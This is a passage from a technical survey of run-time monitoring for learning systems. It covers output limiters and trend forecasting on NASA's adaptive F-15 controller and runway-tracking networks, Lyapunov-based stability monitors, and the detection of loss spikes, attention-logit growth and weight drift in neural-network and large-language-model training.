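where Δ is the normal distance between the command and the edge, R is the drift rate, and dt is the time step. The lower edge follows the mirror image of this rule. If the command rises slowly, the upper edge stays Δ above it. If the command rises faster than R, the edge falls behind and the command catches up with it.

Larson and colleagues give the constants for the F-15. The network's pitch command is an angular acceleration, measured in degrees per second squared. Before any simulated failure, Δ is 52 and the edge can drift by only 1 unit per second. Suppose a fault makes the command climb from zero at 1,000 units per second:

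1. At the start, the upper edge is at 52.
2. After about 0.05 seconds, the command reaches the edge. The limiter holds it there, tells the network to stop learning and starts a persistence timer.
3. Over the next 0.10 seconds, the edge drifts up by 0.1. The flight computers receive a command of about 52, although the network's own command has climbed to about 150.
4. At about 0.15 seconds the timer runs out, and the fallback controller takes over.

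Even if the aircraft responded perfectly, these commands would add only about 6.5 degrees per second to its pitch rate, while the tighter set of fixed limits allowed 45. If the command had turned back before the timer ran out, the timer would have reset to zero and the network would have stayed engaged. Learning has to stop while the limiter holds the command. During that time, the network's corrections do not fully reach the aircraft, so the error would persist and the learning rule would keep changing the weights.

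A damaged aircraft needs larger and faster corrections, so NASA loosened the window after a simulated failure. With a stabilator locked at its normal position, the edge of the window could move at 50 units per second for the first three seconds and at 90 after that. A faulty command that then climbed at 80 units per second would never reach the edge. The design therefore includes a fixed range limit, set at 300 for pitch, which such a command would reach in under four seconds. Napolitano and colleagues point out that without this limit, a slowly changing signal could grow indefinitely.

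### Tests of the limiter

With the floating limiter, the acceleration in the pitch hardover reached about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g. In another simulation, with a failed canard, a hardover peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter and 11 g without it. With the left stabilator locked, the peaks were about 2.5 g and 8.5 g. A peak of 2.5 g is 1.5 g above level flight, within the 2 g that the pilots allowed. In the canard case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit without the limiter, but stayed well below NASA's 80 per cent cut-off with it.

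The harm a hardover does depends on what the aircraft is doing when the hardover starts. The engineers therefore simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, with one hardover per run, and moved the hardover's starting point by 0.5 seconds each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. The manoeuvres included complete rolls, tightening turns at 4 g and roll reversals at 3 g. If the loads in any run exceeded the 80 per cent cut-off, the team did not fly that test condition unless further analysis showed that the scripted stick movements had contributed to the high loads. In those cases, they repeated the runs with stick movements recorded from pilots and flew the condition only if the loads stayed within the cut-off.

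In a few cases the limiter disengaged the network too readily, sometimes within a few time frames after it was engaged. This typically happened in pitch, with the most severe simulated failures. Recorded stick movements solved this problem too, because the pilots had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability. The recordings were more realistic than a script, but they made the result depend on how those pilots flew.

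Napolitano's team also triggered the alarm in a simulation by locking the right stabilator at 7 seconds and releasing it at 15. The network's roll command reached the edge of its window 0.275 seconds after the release, and the alarm followed 0.125 seconds later. These times mean little, because the team chose the settings only for demonstration. The aircraft had just recovered, but the network's correction was still changing. A sudden repair can trigger any limit on the rate of change, just as sudden damage can.

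### Trends and the time left

The floating limiter acts once the command has caught up with the edge. Output trending tries to estimate in advance when the output will reach a limit. The monitor fits a straight line to the most recent outputs and uses its slope:

time to limit = (limit − current output) / slope

If the pitch command is at 120 and rising by 30 units per second, it will reach the range limit of 300 in 6 seconds.

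The estimated time depends heavily on the length of the window. For a line fitted to N evenly spaced readings over T seconds, the uncertainty in the slope is roughly 3.5σ/(T√N), where σ is the random scatter in each reading. With a scatter of 5 units and 80 readings over one second, the uncertainty is about 2 units per second, and the estimated time lies between about 5.6 and 6.4 seconds. With 20 readings over a quarter of a second, the uncertainty is about 15 units per second, which widens the range to 4 to 12 seconds. A longer window gives a steadier slope but responds more slowly to changes. Successive readings in flight are correlated, so the true uncertainty would be larger than this formula gives.

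A trend can reveal a problem while the monitored value is still far from its limit. In one of NASA's piloted simulations of a healthy aircraft, the network's yaw command kept growing throughout each test. The command stayed small, and disengaging the network caused only minor disturbances, but the aircraft had no fault that would have required a growing correction.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) uses several signals to predict a limit violation 0.25 seconds ahead. The simulated aircraft has fixed but uncertain characteristics, and the pilot pushes the rudder fully one way and then the other, for a second each way. A flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. At each step, a linear formula predicts the aircraft's state from its last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart. The monitor then checks whether the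 predicted state is closer to examples from unsafe simulated flights or safe ones.

The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past examples to control the rate of missed alarms. With 50 unsafe examples and a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, the method sets the threshold so that 46 of the 50 would have triggered the alarm. In tests on 500 new flights, the miss rate stayed below the permitted level. A simpler monitor that compared the predicted sideways acceleration with the limit performed at least as well, and much better than one that used the current acceleration. Prediction therefore mattered more than the elaborate comparison, at least when the safety limit was a single known number.

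The guarantee on missed alarms assumes that the real aircraft is like a random draw from the simulated ones. A network that learns during the manoeuvre could break that assumption by changing how the aircraft responds.

### Rules about duration and frequency

Some faults are easier to describe with a rule about time than with a slope. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules, for example that a condition must always hold, must have held for the past two seconds, or must come true within five minutes. Software can check the rule at every time step. The floating limiter's persistence timer is a simple example, since it requires the command to stay at the edge for 0.10 seconds.

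*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) applies temporal logic to a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. The network's weights are fixed during use, but the team notes that a monitor could also read a network's internal values, which would be important if the network were adapting.

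The first step was to decide how far the aircraft could stray from the centreline before a run counted as a failure. A statistical tool ran the system in a flight simulator from many starting positions, concentrating on those near the boundary between success and failure. With a limit of 30 feet, almost every run failed. About half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. Aircraft that started to the left of the centreline did better than those that started to the right.

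These runs took place in clear conditions at 9 a.m. When the team varied the time of day but kept the limit at 40 feet, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The designers had trained the network on bright images, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture. A limit chosen from morning runs could therefore produce many correct alarms later in the day.

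The monitor, a system called R2U2, usually checks its rules once or ten times a second. One rule concerns the network's estimate of the heading error:

raise an alarm if the estimate has been outside ±10 degrees throughout the past 2 seconds

The monitor accepts an estimate of 12 degrees that lasts 1.5 seconds, because the controller can absorb a brief error. A separate rule allows at most three such excursions in 20 seconds, so repeated short errors still cause an alarm. Other rules require the aircraft to roll forward at less than 5 metres per second and to reach the end of the runway in four to five minutes. The monitor can also apply rules to quantities derived from the outputs. It can use the outputs' rate of change to follow the aircraft's motion, their sum over time to find a persistent bias, and their frequency content to detect oscillation.

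The rules are easy to read and to check against the requirements. But the paper reports success rates only for the steering system, not for the monitor, so it does not establish how many failures the rules would catch or how many false alarms they would raise. In a later paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann add rules for switching between networks that perform well in different conditions. One rule requires poor image quality to persist for 10 seconds, which prevents rapid switching back and forth. The monitor can also use trends in conditions to anticipate when the current network will leave its safe region. He and Schumann left forecasting a network's decline to future work.

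### Forecasting a safety measure

Most run-time monitors report only whether a system has violated a constraint and do not estimate how likely it is to fail, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out. A forecast can supply that probability. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tested this on a smaller network that does the same centreline job. Their safety measure is

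actual distance from the centreline − 5 metres

so a value of zero or more is a violation. A second network, the forecaster, receives the past nine seconds of this measure and of the steering network's outputs, along with conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. It predicts a range of possible values for each of the next three seconds, which the study takes as the minimum time a person needs to take over. The monitor raises an alarm if a chosen point in that range reaches zero.

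The choice of point on the forecast distribution determines the balance between missed violations and false alarms. The team trained and tested several forecasters on nearly 2,000 simulated runs. With the median forecast, the best forecaster missed an average of 729 violations and raised 348 false alarms. With a cautious forecast, which the true value should exceed only 0.5 per cent of the time, it missed 17 violations but raised about 4,000 false alarms, although 92 per cent of its alarms were still correct.

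Many of these predictions were probably easy, because in many of the runs the aircraft settled on a line more than 5 metres from the true one, and an aircraft that is already too far out will usually still be too far out three seconds later. Violations of a second safety limit, a heading error of 5 degrees, were less common and much harder to forecast. The cautious setting caught 93 per cent of them, but only 31 per cent of its alarms were correct. Forecasts were also less accurate overall at 12 seconds ahead than at 3.

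Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, estimate the risk of a coming violation from the latest observations and a model of the system. The model describes how the system moves between hidden states and how likely each state is to produce a given observation. It gives each probability as an interval because limited data cannot determine its exact value. In their experiments, their monitor worked better than monitors that relied on collected data without a model of the system.

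A forecaster or model built from past runs becomes less reliable if the network it describes keeps learning. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor with an explicit restriction on learning: engineers can update the controller and the barrier certificate only between episodes of use. A barrier certificate is a function of the system's state used to show that the system will stay within a safe region. The monitor accumulates evidence that this function is not behaving as the proof requires, and it keeps the chance of a false alarm in each episode below a chosen level, however long the episode lasts. It would suit a model that its developers retrain from time to time, but not the F-15 network, which learned in flight.

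### Outputs spread over many inputs

A classifier that handles unrelated inputs, such as emails from different people, has no smooth output to extrapolate. A monitor can instead compare how often the classifier gives each answer with its past rate. If a spam filter normally flags 10 per cent of messages, the share it flags in a batch of 1,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so a jump to 20 per cent would almost certainly be a real change. This check would also quickly reveal the collapse described earlier, in which an adapting network assigned every image to the same class.

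A change in the share of messages that the filter flags may come from the messages rather than the filter, since a wave of spam should raise that share. Naveed and colleagues note that engineers use shifts in predictions as a substitute for measured accuracy, but that such shifts rarely occur without other changes in the data. Accuracy can also fall without a shift in predictions. If, in every 1,000 messages, the filter starts to miss 50 spam messages and wrongly flag 50 legitimate ones, it makes 100 new mistakes but still flags 10 per cent of messages.

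### Wrong outputs that look normal

All of these checks can miss an output that is wrong but stays within its range and changes smoothly. With the F-15's initial settings, the floating limiter would not act on a faulty pitch command that jumped to 50 units and stayed there, because the edge of its window is at 52. The rest of the controller would work against the command, and the fixed limits on the aircraft's motion would still apply. NASA's published tests of the limiter used hardovers, the faults it handles best.

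The runway network is a clearer example because its error occurred without an inserted fault. In many of Sharifi's simulations, the network mistook an imaginary line, parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 metres away, for the centreline. While an aircraft steadily follows such a line, the network's estimates of distance and heading error stay near zero, without sudden jumps or a trend towards a limit, and they would satisfy the rules on heading and excursions. Sharifi's monitor could detect the error only because it also received the aircraft's actual distance from the centreline, which GPS could provide on a real aircraft.

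## Training stability: whether learning is settling or diverging

Training stability gives some indication of how a network's output will change. When learning diverges, each adaptation step leaves the weights further from suitable values than the one before. The output can stay normal for a while after this starts, so a monitor that tracks learning may raise an alarm earlier than one that tracks only the output.

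### Stable learning and a stable aircraft

Learning is stable if the weights settle after a disturbance such as a change in the data. This is different from the stability of the aircraft, which is its ability to return to steady flight after a disturbance such as a gust, and neither guarantees the other. A network with frozen weights cannot diverge, but the correction stored in those weights may still make the aircraft oscillate. Conversely, the Dynamic Cell Structure could have diverged on the F-15's 2003 flights without disturbing the aircraft, because its output never reached the controller.

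Jacklin and colleagues warn that when a network controls an aircraft, badly learned parameters can make the controller's commands swing widely, and these swings then change the data the network learns from. Well-established methods for checking a controller's stability, such as Bode and Nyquist plots, assume fixed parameters. Engineers therefore have to freeze the learning to use them, even though the learning is what they most need to check.

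### Lyapunov functions

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov devised a method that does not require freezing the system or solving its equations. An engineer looks for a single number V, calculated from the system's state x, that behaves like stored energy. The state is measured so that x = 0 at the solution where the system should settle. For a system that changes in steps, V must meet three conditions in a region around that solution:

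1. V(0) = 0, so V is zero at the solution.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other x, so V is positive everywhere else.
3. V(next x) − V(current x) ≤ 0, so no step increases V.

A system that meets these conditions and starts close to the solution stays close to it. If V strictly decreases at every step until the system reaches the solution, the system also moves towards the solution over time.

Suppose a network has a single weight w whose best value is 3, and each step applies the general learning rule with an error of 3 − w. Let x = w − 3 be the weight's offset from its best value, and let V = x². A step with gain G changes x to (1 − G)x. If the weight starts at 5, V starts at 4. A gain of 0.5 halves x at each step, so V falls to 1 and then to 0.25. A gain of 2.5 multiplies x by −1.5 at each step, so the weight jumps from 5 to 0 and then to 7.5, while V rises to 9 and then to 20.25.

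For real networks, engineers can sometimes prove in advance that a suitable V exists. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, proved that learning converges within a bounded time in several types of network, including the Dynamic Cell Structure and sigma-pi networks, but only when the training data do not vary. Jacklin and colleagues add that a Lyapunov analysis can show that the error will end up within some bound without giving the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it, both of which a pilot would need to know.

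In flight the data vary and the best weights are unknown, so a monitor cannot calculate how far the network's weights are from them. Instead, it calculates a Lyapunov-like function, V, which should shrink as the network comes to match its latest data. After each adaptation step, the monitor calculates V from the new data and the network's current state and compares it with the previous value. New data can briefly raise V even when learning is sound, but if V keeps rising or stays high, learning is not settling.

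### Two simulated failures

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues tested this idea at West Virginia University with an F-15 flight simulator. They monitored one of the five networks that made up the F-15's Dynamic Cell Structure. Each run lasted about 10 seconds and produced 200 frames of data, each containing seven numbers: four sensor readings and the errors in three stability and control derivatives.

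The team built four Lyapunov-like functions to track different aspects of how the Dynamic Cell Structure moves its nodes and adjusts the links between them. The paper gives no formulas, but describes the functions as comparing distances within the network with distances in the training data. Different data sets affected the four functions to different degrees, so one could reveal a problem that hardly changed another.

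The team inserted a failure at frame 100 of each run. In one run the left stabilator locked three degrees from its normal position, and in the other the right aileron lost half its surface. None of the functions showed a large spike before the stabilator locked, but they spiked at frame 100 in both runs. With the locked stabilator, they fell close to zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer with the damaged aileron, which the team expected because that failure was more severe. A separate detector for unusual inputs also responded to both failures.

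Liu's team concluded that the monitors had detected the failures and that the network's output should be trusted much less while the functions were high. The spikes show intense adaptation, but the network was supposed to adapt to this damage, and the later fall in the functions suggests that it was doing so. An alarm that disengaged the network at frame 100 would have removed it when it was needed. Learning did not diverge in either run, so neither tested the fault that a stability monitor most needs to detect.

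Two runs are also too few to estimate how often the monitors fail. A monitor that detects half of all failures would have a 25 per cent chance of detecting both. The healthy part of each run lasted five seconds, and a monitor that averaged one false alarm a minute would usually raise none in that time.

The time V takes to settle is a better basis for an alarm than the height of its spike. Yerramalla's dissertation includes a method for predicting, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. A monitor could raise an alarm when the network takes longer than predicted. Yerramalla also evaluated the monitors with ROC curves, which show how the detection and false-alarm rates change with the threshold. However, in *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems*, Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006) call stability only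 "a heuristic measure of reliability".

These monitors suit a network that learns from each sample as it arrives. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* explains that they are very sensitive by design because every control cycle brings a new data point. Deep networks, which have many layers of nodes, usually learn from batches of samples, and engineers monitor their training with other quantities.

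### The limit on step size

The most common of these quantities is the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network's answers are on a batch of data. The gradient shows how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. In gradient descent, every step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which plays the same part as the learning gain. A simple case shows how large it can be. Suppose the loss is ½λx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the sides of the valley rise. The gradient is λx, so each step gives

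new x = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The weight's distance from its best value shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature λ must be below 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 multiplies the distance by −0.5 at each step, so the weight overshoots but settles. A curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so after ten steps the weight is about 58 times as far from its best value as when it started.

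A network with many weights can move in many directions, each with its own curvature, and high curvature in just one of them can make the whole network diverge. The total loss may still fall at first. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a network starts 10 units from the best point in a direction with a curvature of 1, and 0.01 units away in a direction with a curvature of 25. The total loss falls for nine steps, from 50 to about 9.4, because the loss from the first direction falls by more than the loss from the second rises. Three steps later, the total is back up to 25.

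An alarm that goes off whenever the largest curvature, known as the sharpness, exceeds 2/η would often be false on deep networks. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that sharpness tends to rise during training until it hovers near 2/η. When it crosses this limit, the weights swing more and more widely along the direction of largest curvature, as the formula predicts, but some effect then keeps the sharpness from rising further. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) gives an example in which the loss keeps falling even after the sharpness levels off at the limit.

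The simple formula fails here because it treats the curvature as fixed, but in a real network it changes as the weights move. The results also depend on how the network trains. The original work used all the training data at every step, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that training on small batches requires a different measure of sharpness. The limit therefore explains how learning can diverge, but crossing it is weak evidence that learning has diverged.

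### Loss spikes

Developers of large language models mostly watch the loss itself. A sudden jump in a loss that has been falling smoothly is called a loss spike. These models do most of their learning before release, but the same instability can occur when developers retrain them later.

Some spikes occur when training temporarily exceeds the step-size limit. Adam, a widely used optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes), divides each change by a running average of recent gradient sizes. According to *COPUS* (2026), when developers enlarge the batches and raise the learning rate to match, the running average still reflects the old gradients, so the changes are too large for a few steps. Such spikes are predictable and usually harmless. In *Musec* (2026), every optimizer tested produced a spike near step 400, when the schedule raised the learning rate by 52 per cent, doubled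 the batch size and widened the span of text the model could use at once.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes an automatic loss monitor in unusual detail. Every 30 minutes, it reads the loss at each step over the past 35 minutes and applies two tests:

- It notifies the engineers if the loss exceeds 0.95 for five steps in a row and 0.99 at least once among them.
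- It restarts training from a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, if the loss exceeds 0.97 for ten steps in a row and 1.2 at least once among them.

The system saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so a restart usually discards little work.

The limits are fixed values of the loss, so they suit only part of a run. The largest model trained in two phases on different data. Its average loss was 0.88 near the end of the first phase, 1.10 at the start of the second and 0.98 at the end of the second. With the limits above, healthy training in the second phase would have met the 0.97 condition much of the time. The team notes that engineers have to reset the limits when the normal range of the loss changes.

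To count spikes across all six models, the team used a relative measure:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance between recent losses and their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z stays below 2 for three steps. In one example, the loss jumped from about 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a z of about 15. A loss of about 0.95 would have counted as a spike at that point.

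A relative measure can miss a loss that rises and stays high. *EnergyCal* (2026) uses the median of the previous 101 losses, so if the loss jumps to a new level, that level becomes the median after 51 steps. *EnergyCal* therefore also reports the highest loss in the run and the final loss on separate test data. *K2-Horizon* uses a window of 1 per cent of the run, which is over 2,000 steps for the largest model, so its median takes much longer to reach a new level.

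### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Restarting from a checkpoint discards the changes a spike made to the weights, but the checkpoint may already contain the cause. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Training resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Over ten such restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538 and five of them spiked there. The model got past this point only when training went back to step 196,000. Further spikes followed, and training restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem.

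The team deliberately let the monitor restart training repeatedly from the same checkpoint. If training keeps failing at the same step, the engineers infer that the checkpoint may be at fault and decide how far back to go. The largest model was rolled back beyond its latest checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike.

One older remedy assumes that the data cause the spikes. The developers of PaLM, a 2022 language model from Google, went back about 100 steps after a spike and skipped the batches that had triggered it. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping individual batches does not cure a model's tendency to spike. Giving adjustable weights to the layers that rescale signals inside a small language model worked better in those experiments, making spikes much rarer.

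Resuming from a checkpoint can help engineers find the cause of instability. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes sharp spikes from which training did not recover. Resuming from a nearby checkpoint often avoided them, which suggested a numerical fault. Simulations pointed to rounding errors in the optimizer. The team changed the number format for that calculation, and the spikes did not return.

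The learning rate may also affect stability. Five of the six *K2-Horizon* models kept their highest learning rate throughout the main stage of training, and spikes continued late into their runs. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell steadily, 91 per cent of spikes came in the first 40 per cent of training. The team suspects that the constant rate explains the difference. If so, lowering the learning rate of a network that keeps learning in service would make it more stable but less able to adapt.

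### Warnings before a spike

*K2-Horizon* found that the gradient norm, a single number for the overall size of the gradient, gives little warning of a spike in the loss. The signal was clear only in the last ten steps before a spike, and it may have been the start of the spike itself. When the norm (on a logarithmic scale) was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase of training and 1.8 times as high in the second.

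That is too weak for an alarm. The first phase took at least 210,000 steps and produced 267 spikes, including those on stretches of training that the team later discarded, so a spike began at most at about one step in 800. Even when the gradient norm is two standard deviations above its mean, the chance of a spike starting at the next step is below half a per cent. The norm is more useful for automatic correction. The training system scaled the gradient down whenever the norm exceeded 1.0, which happened at about 1.5 per cent of steps in the first phase and 0.5 per cent in the second.

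The recent history of the loss may give more warning. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) trained small language-model-style networks to do modular addition, as on a clock face. They set their warning thresholds on some runs and tested them on others. One rule used an estimate of the recent loss curve's complexity, and the other used its roughness, which compares step-to-step changes with overall variation. The complexity rule gave warning of 22 of the 23 spikes and the simpler roughness rule gave warning of all 23, counting warnings up to 500 steps ahead.

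Both rules raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. At that rate, the first phase of training the largest *K2-Horizon* model would have produced about 51 false alarms. That could be acceptable if each alarm only triggered an extra checkpoint, but not if it stopped the run. There is also no evidence that thresholds set on small networks doing arithmetic would work for a large language model.

### Attention logits

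Engineers can also monitor attention logits, which are scores inside the network that may cause a spike. Language models use attention to set how much each word draws on the others. A unit called an attention head calculates a query for one word and a key for another, then multiplies them to get a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to 100 per cent. Logits of 2 and 1 give shares of 73 and 27 per cent, but logits of 20 and 10 give one word almost the entire share. Very large logits can also cause numerical errors.

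*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot AI trained a language model with a trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) without a loss spike. The company used the Muon optimizer, which helps a model learn more from each token than the main alternative does but makes attention logits grow. In an earlier test on a model with 53 billion weights, the largest logits quickly passed 1,000, a level that usually leads to spikes and sometimes to divergence.

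*Kimi K2* therefore combines a monitor with an automatic correction called QK-Clip. After each step, it takes the largest logit from every attention head and compares it with a limit of 100. If a head's logit is too large, the system calculates

γ = 100 / largest logit

and, in the standard form of attention, multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by √γ. If the largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25 and both sets of weights are halved, which brings the logit back to 100. Heads below the limit stay unchanged. The network has already calculated the logits in order to produce its output, so the check costs little.

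The largest logits in Kimi K2 soon reached 100 and stayed there until about 30 per cent of the way through training, when they began to fall on their own. The evidence that Muon needs QK-Clip comes from a smaller model, so the Kimi K2 run does not show how many spikes QK-Clip prevented.

Later models use the same method with different settings. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a language model, checks the logits every 10 steps and uses a limit of 100 for most of training and 200 for a stage with very long texts. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a driving system, sets the limit at 1,000 and reports a smoother loss with clipping than without it. This tenfold difference suggests that no single value marks the start of danger. Clipping may not be enough at high learning rates. In the *Musec* experiments, a small language model trained with Kimi K2's optimizer at a learning rate of 0.2 still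 oscillated throughout training. *Musec* presents a competing method, so its researchers had an interest in finding this weakness.

### Instability behind a smooth loss

Step 3.5 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. During training, the outputs of one or two experts in the deepest layers grew enormously while the others stayed normal. The training loss hardly changed, although outputs this large could eventually exceed what the hardware can represent.

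The developers found the problem by comparing the largest expert output in each layer with the median. If most experts have outputs of about 10 and one reaches 1,000, the average over 100 experts only doubles, but the ratio of the largest to the median rises to 100. Limiting the experts' weights only delayed the growth, while limiting the signals inside each expert stopped it. The loss curves looked the same in both cases.

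This kind of monitoring generated nearly six million messages per training step for Step 3.5 Flash, which was trained on 4,096 processors. Processing them within the training loop would have roughly doubled the time per step, so the team sent them to a separate server, which cut the delay to about a tenth of a second.

### Settling on the wrong answer

Stable learning can still settle on the wrong thing. Suppose the best value of the single weight in the earlier example is still 3, but a faulty sensor makes it appear to be 5. If the weight starts at 7, a gain of 0.5 takes it to 6, then 5.5, and so on towards 5. If the monitor measures distance from 5, V falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.25, exactly as it did when the network was learning the right value. The F-15's original network had likewise learned from data for the wrong engine nozzles, and no measure of how well it fitted those data could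 have exposed the mistake. Similarly, a language model's loss falls as the model learns to reproduce false statements that are common in its training text.

The loss can also fall while a network stops using information it is meant to use. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained a text autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a sentence into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the sentence from that code and the words so far. Under a strong penalty that pushed the codes for different sentences to be alike, the decoder learned to predict each word mainly from the words before it, but the loss still fell overall. The researchers exposed the problem by giving the decoder the code for a different sentence, which barely changed its predictions.

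## Weight drift: how far, how fast and in which direction the weights move

Weight drift is movement of the weights that doesn't settle or no longer improves the network's behaviour. The error can stay small while the weights drift, so engineers have to check the weights themselves.

### Measures of movement

The simplest measure is the distance between the current weights and a saved reference copy:

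distance = √((w₁ − r₁)² + (w₂ − r₂)² + …)

Each w is a current weight, and each r is the same weight in the reference copy. The size of a set of weights is its distance from zero, so weights of 3 and 4 have a size of 5. Speed is the size of an update divided by the size of the weights. If an update adds 0.03 to one of these weights and 0.04 to the other, its size is 0.05 and the speed is 1 per cent.

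Weights can change quickly and still end up close to where they started. A hundred updates of size 0.05 move the weights by 5 if they all point in the same direction, but typically by only about 0.5 if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel out. A monitor can tell the two cases apart by comparing the weights' distance from their starting point with the summed size of all the updates, which is 5 in both cases.

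The reference copy of the weights has to stay fixed. If the monitor replaces it after every update, the measured distance never exceeds 0.05, however far the weights move.

Engineers can also set a limit on each weight. A network with a million weights of 0.1 has a weight vector of length 100, so if a single weight grows from 0.1 to 5, the vector moves by only about 5 per cent of its length. A limit on that weight would catch the change. Limits also confine the weights to a known region, which engineers may be able to prove safe.

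### Why weights drift while the error stays small

Sensor noise is one cause of weight drift. Under the F-15's learning rule, each weight changes at a rate proportional to the negative of the error times the input. Suppose one input is calculated from the error and equals it, and noise makes both alternate between +0.1 and −0.1. The error averages zero, so there is nothing to learn, but error times input is always 0.01. With a learning gain of 2, the weight falls by 0.02 a second, so if it starts at zero it reaches −0.5 after 25 seconds.

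Burken and colleagues found this problem in the F-15's network. One input included the controller's own error correction, so it rose and fell with the learning signal. The weight on that input tended to grow in one direction, even when the errors were very small.

Weights can also drift when the inputs vary too little. For example, a network with two weights might have an output of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both inputs staying at 1 in steady flight. If the correct output is 2, weights of 1 and 1 produce it, but so do 6 and −4. Slight noise in the inputs can push the weights apart, and there is almost no error to push them back. If a manoeuvre then changes the inputs to 1 and 0.5, the original weights give 1.5 and the drifted weights give 4.

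Drift is more dangerous inside a control loop. A drifting weight can gradually strengthen the controller's response until the aircraft starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the varied data that steady flight lacked, so learning may correct the weight and end the oscillation. Once the inputs are steady again, the drift resumes. Control engineers call this cycle bursting. The tracking error stays small until the next burst begins, so it gives little warning.

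### Dead zones, damping and weight limits

The classic remedies for weight drift all restrain learning, and all have drawbacks. In the noise example, a dead zone of 0.12 stops the drift completely because the error never exceeds 0.12. But the network then also doesn't correct genuine errors smaller than that.

With L at 0.5, the damping term in the F-15's rule balances the push from the noise once the weight reaches −0.2. This kind of damping disappears when the error does, so it does not shrink weights that have already corrected the error. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, even when the error is zero. At 80 steps a second, a factor of 0.999 would shrink a correct weight to 45 per cent of its value in 10 seconds, unless new errors rebuilt it.

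A weight limit stops the drift at a chosen value but leaves the cause in place, so the weight tends to stay at the limit.

Varied inputs deal with one of the causes of weight drift. In *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning*, Gilra and Gerstner (2017) trained a simulated network to predict the motion of an oscillator. They fed it rapidly changing random commands and stopped updating the weights once the error levelled off. Learning took 50,000 seconds of simulated time, or about 14 hours. A damaged aircraft needs help within seconds, and random commands could make its situation worse.

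### F-15 flights with reduced stability

Bosworth describes flights in which the weights of the F-15's neural network kept changing even though the network was helping. NASA made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Engineers multiplied the normal response by a factor ranging from 1 (a healthy aircraft) to −1.75.

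To set the dead zones, they flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with no failure, recorded the errors and made each dead zone 120 per cent of what they had observed. A weight therefore moved only when its error was larger than a healthy aircraft would normally produce.

To measure the stability margins, the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster (a frequency sweep). The engineers combined the aircraft's measured response with a mathematical model of the controller to find the loop gain, which is how strongly the controller reacts to the aircraft's motion. A destabilised aircraft goes out of control if the loop gain is too low and oscillates if it is too high. The table shows how far the gain could fall, and how much further the response could lag (the phase margin), before stability was lost.

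| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, no adaptation | Tolerable fall in gain, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12.4° | not flown |

Adaptation made little difference in the mildest failure but restored most of the lost margin in the more severe ones. These margins assume fixed weights. Because the weights changed during each sweep, Bosworth used their averages, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Margins calculated from the weights at different moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable.

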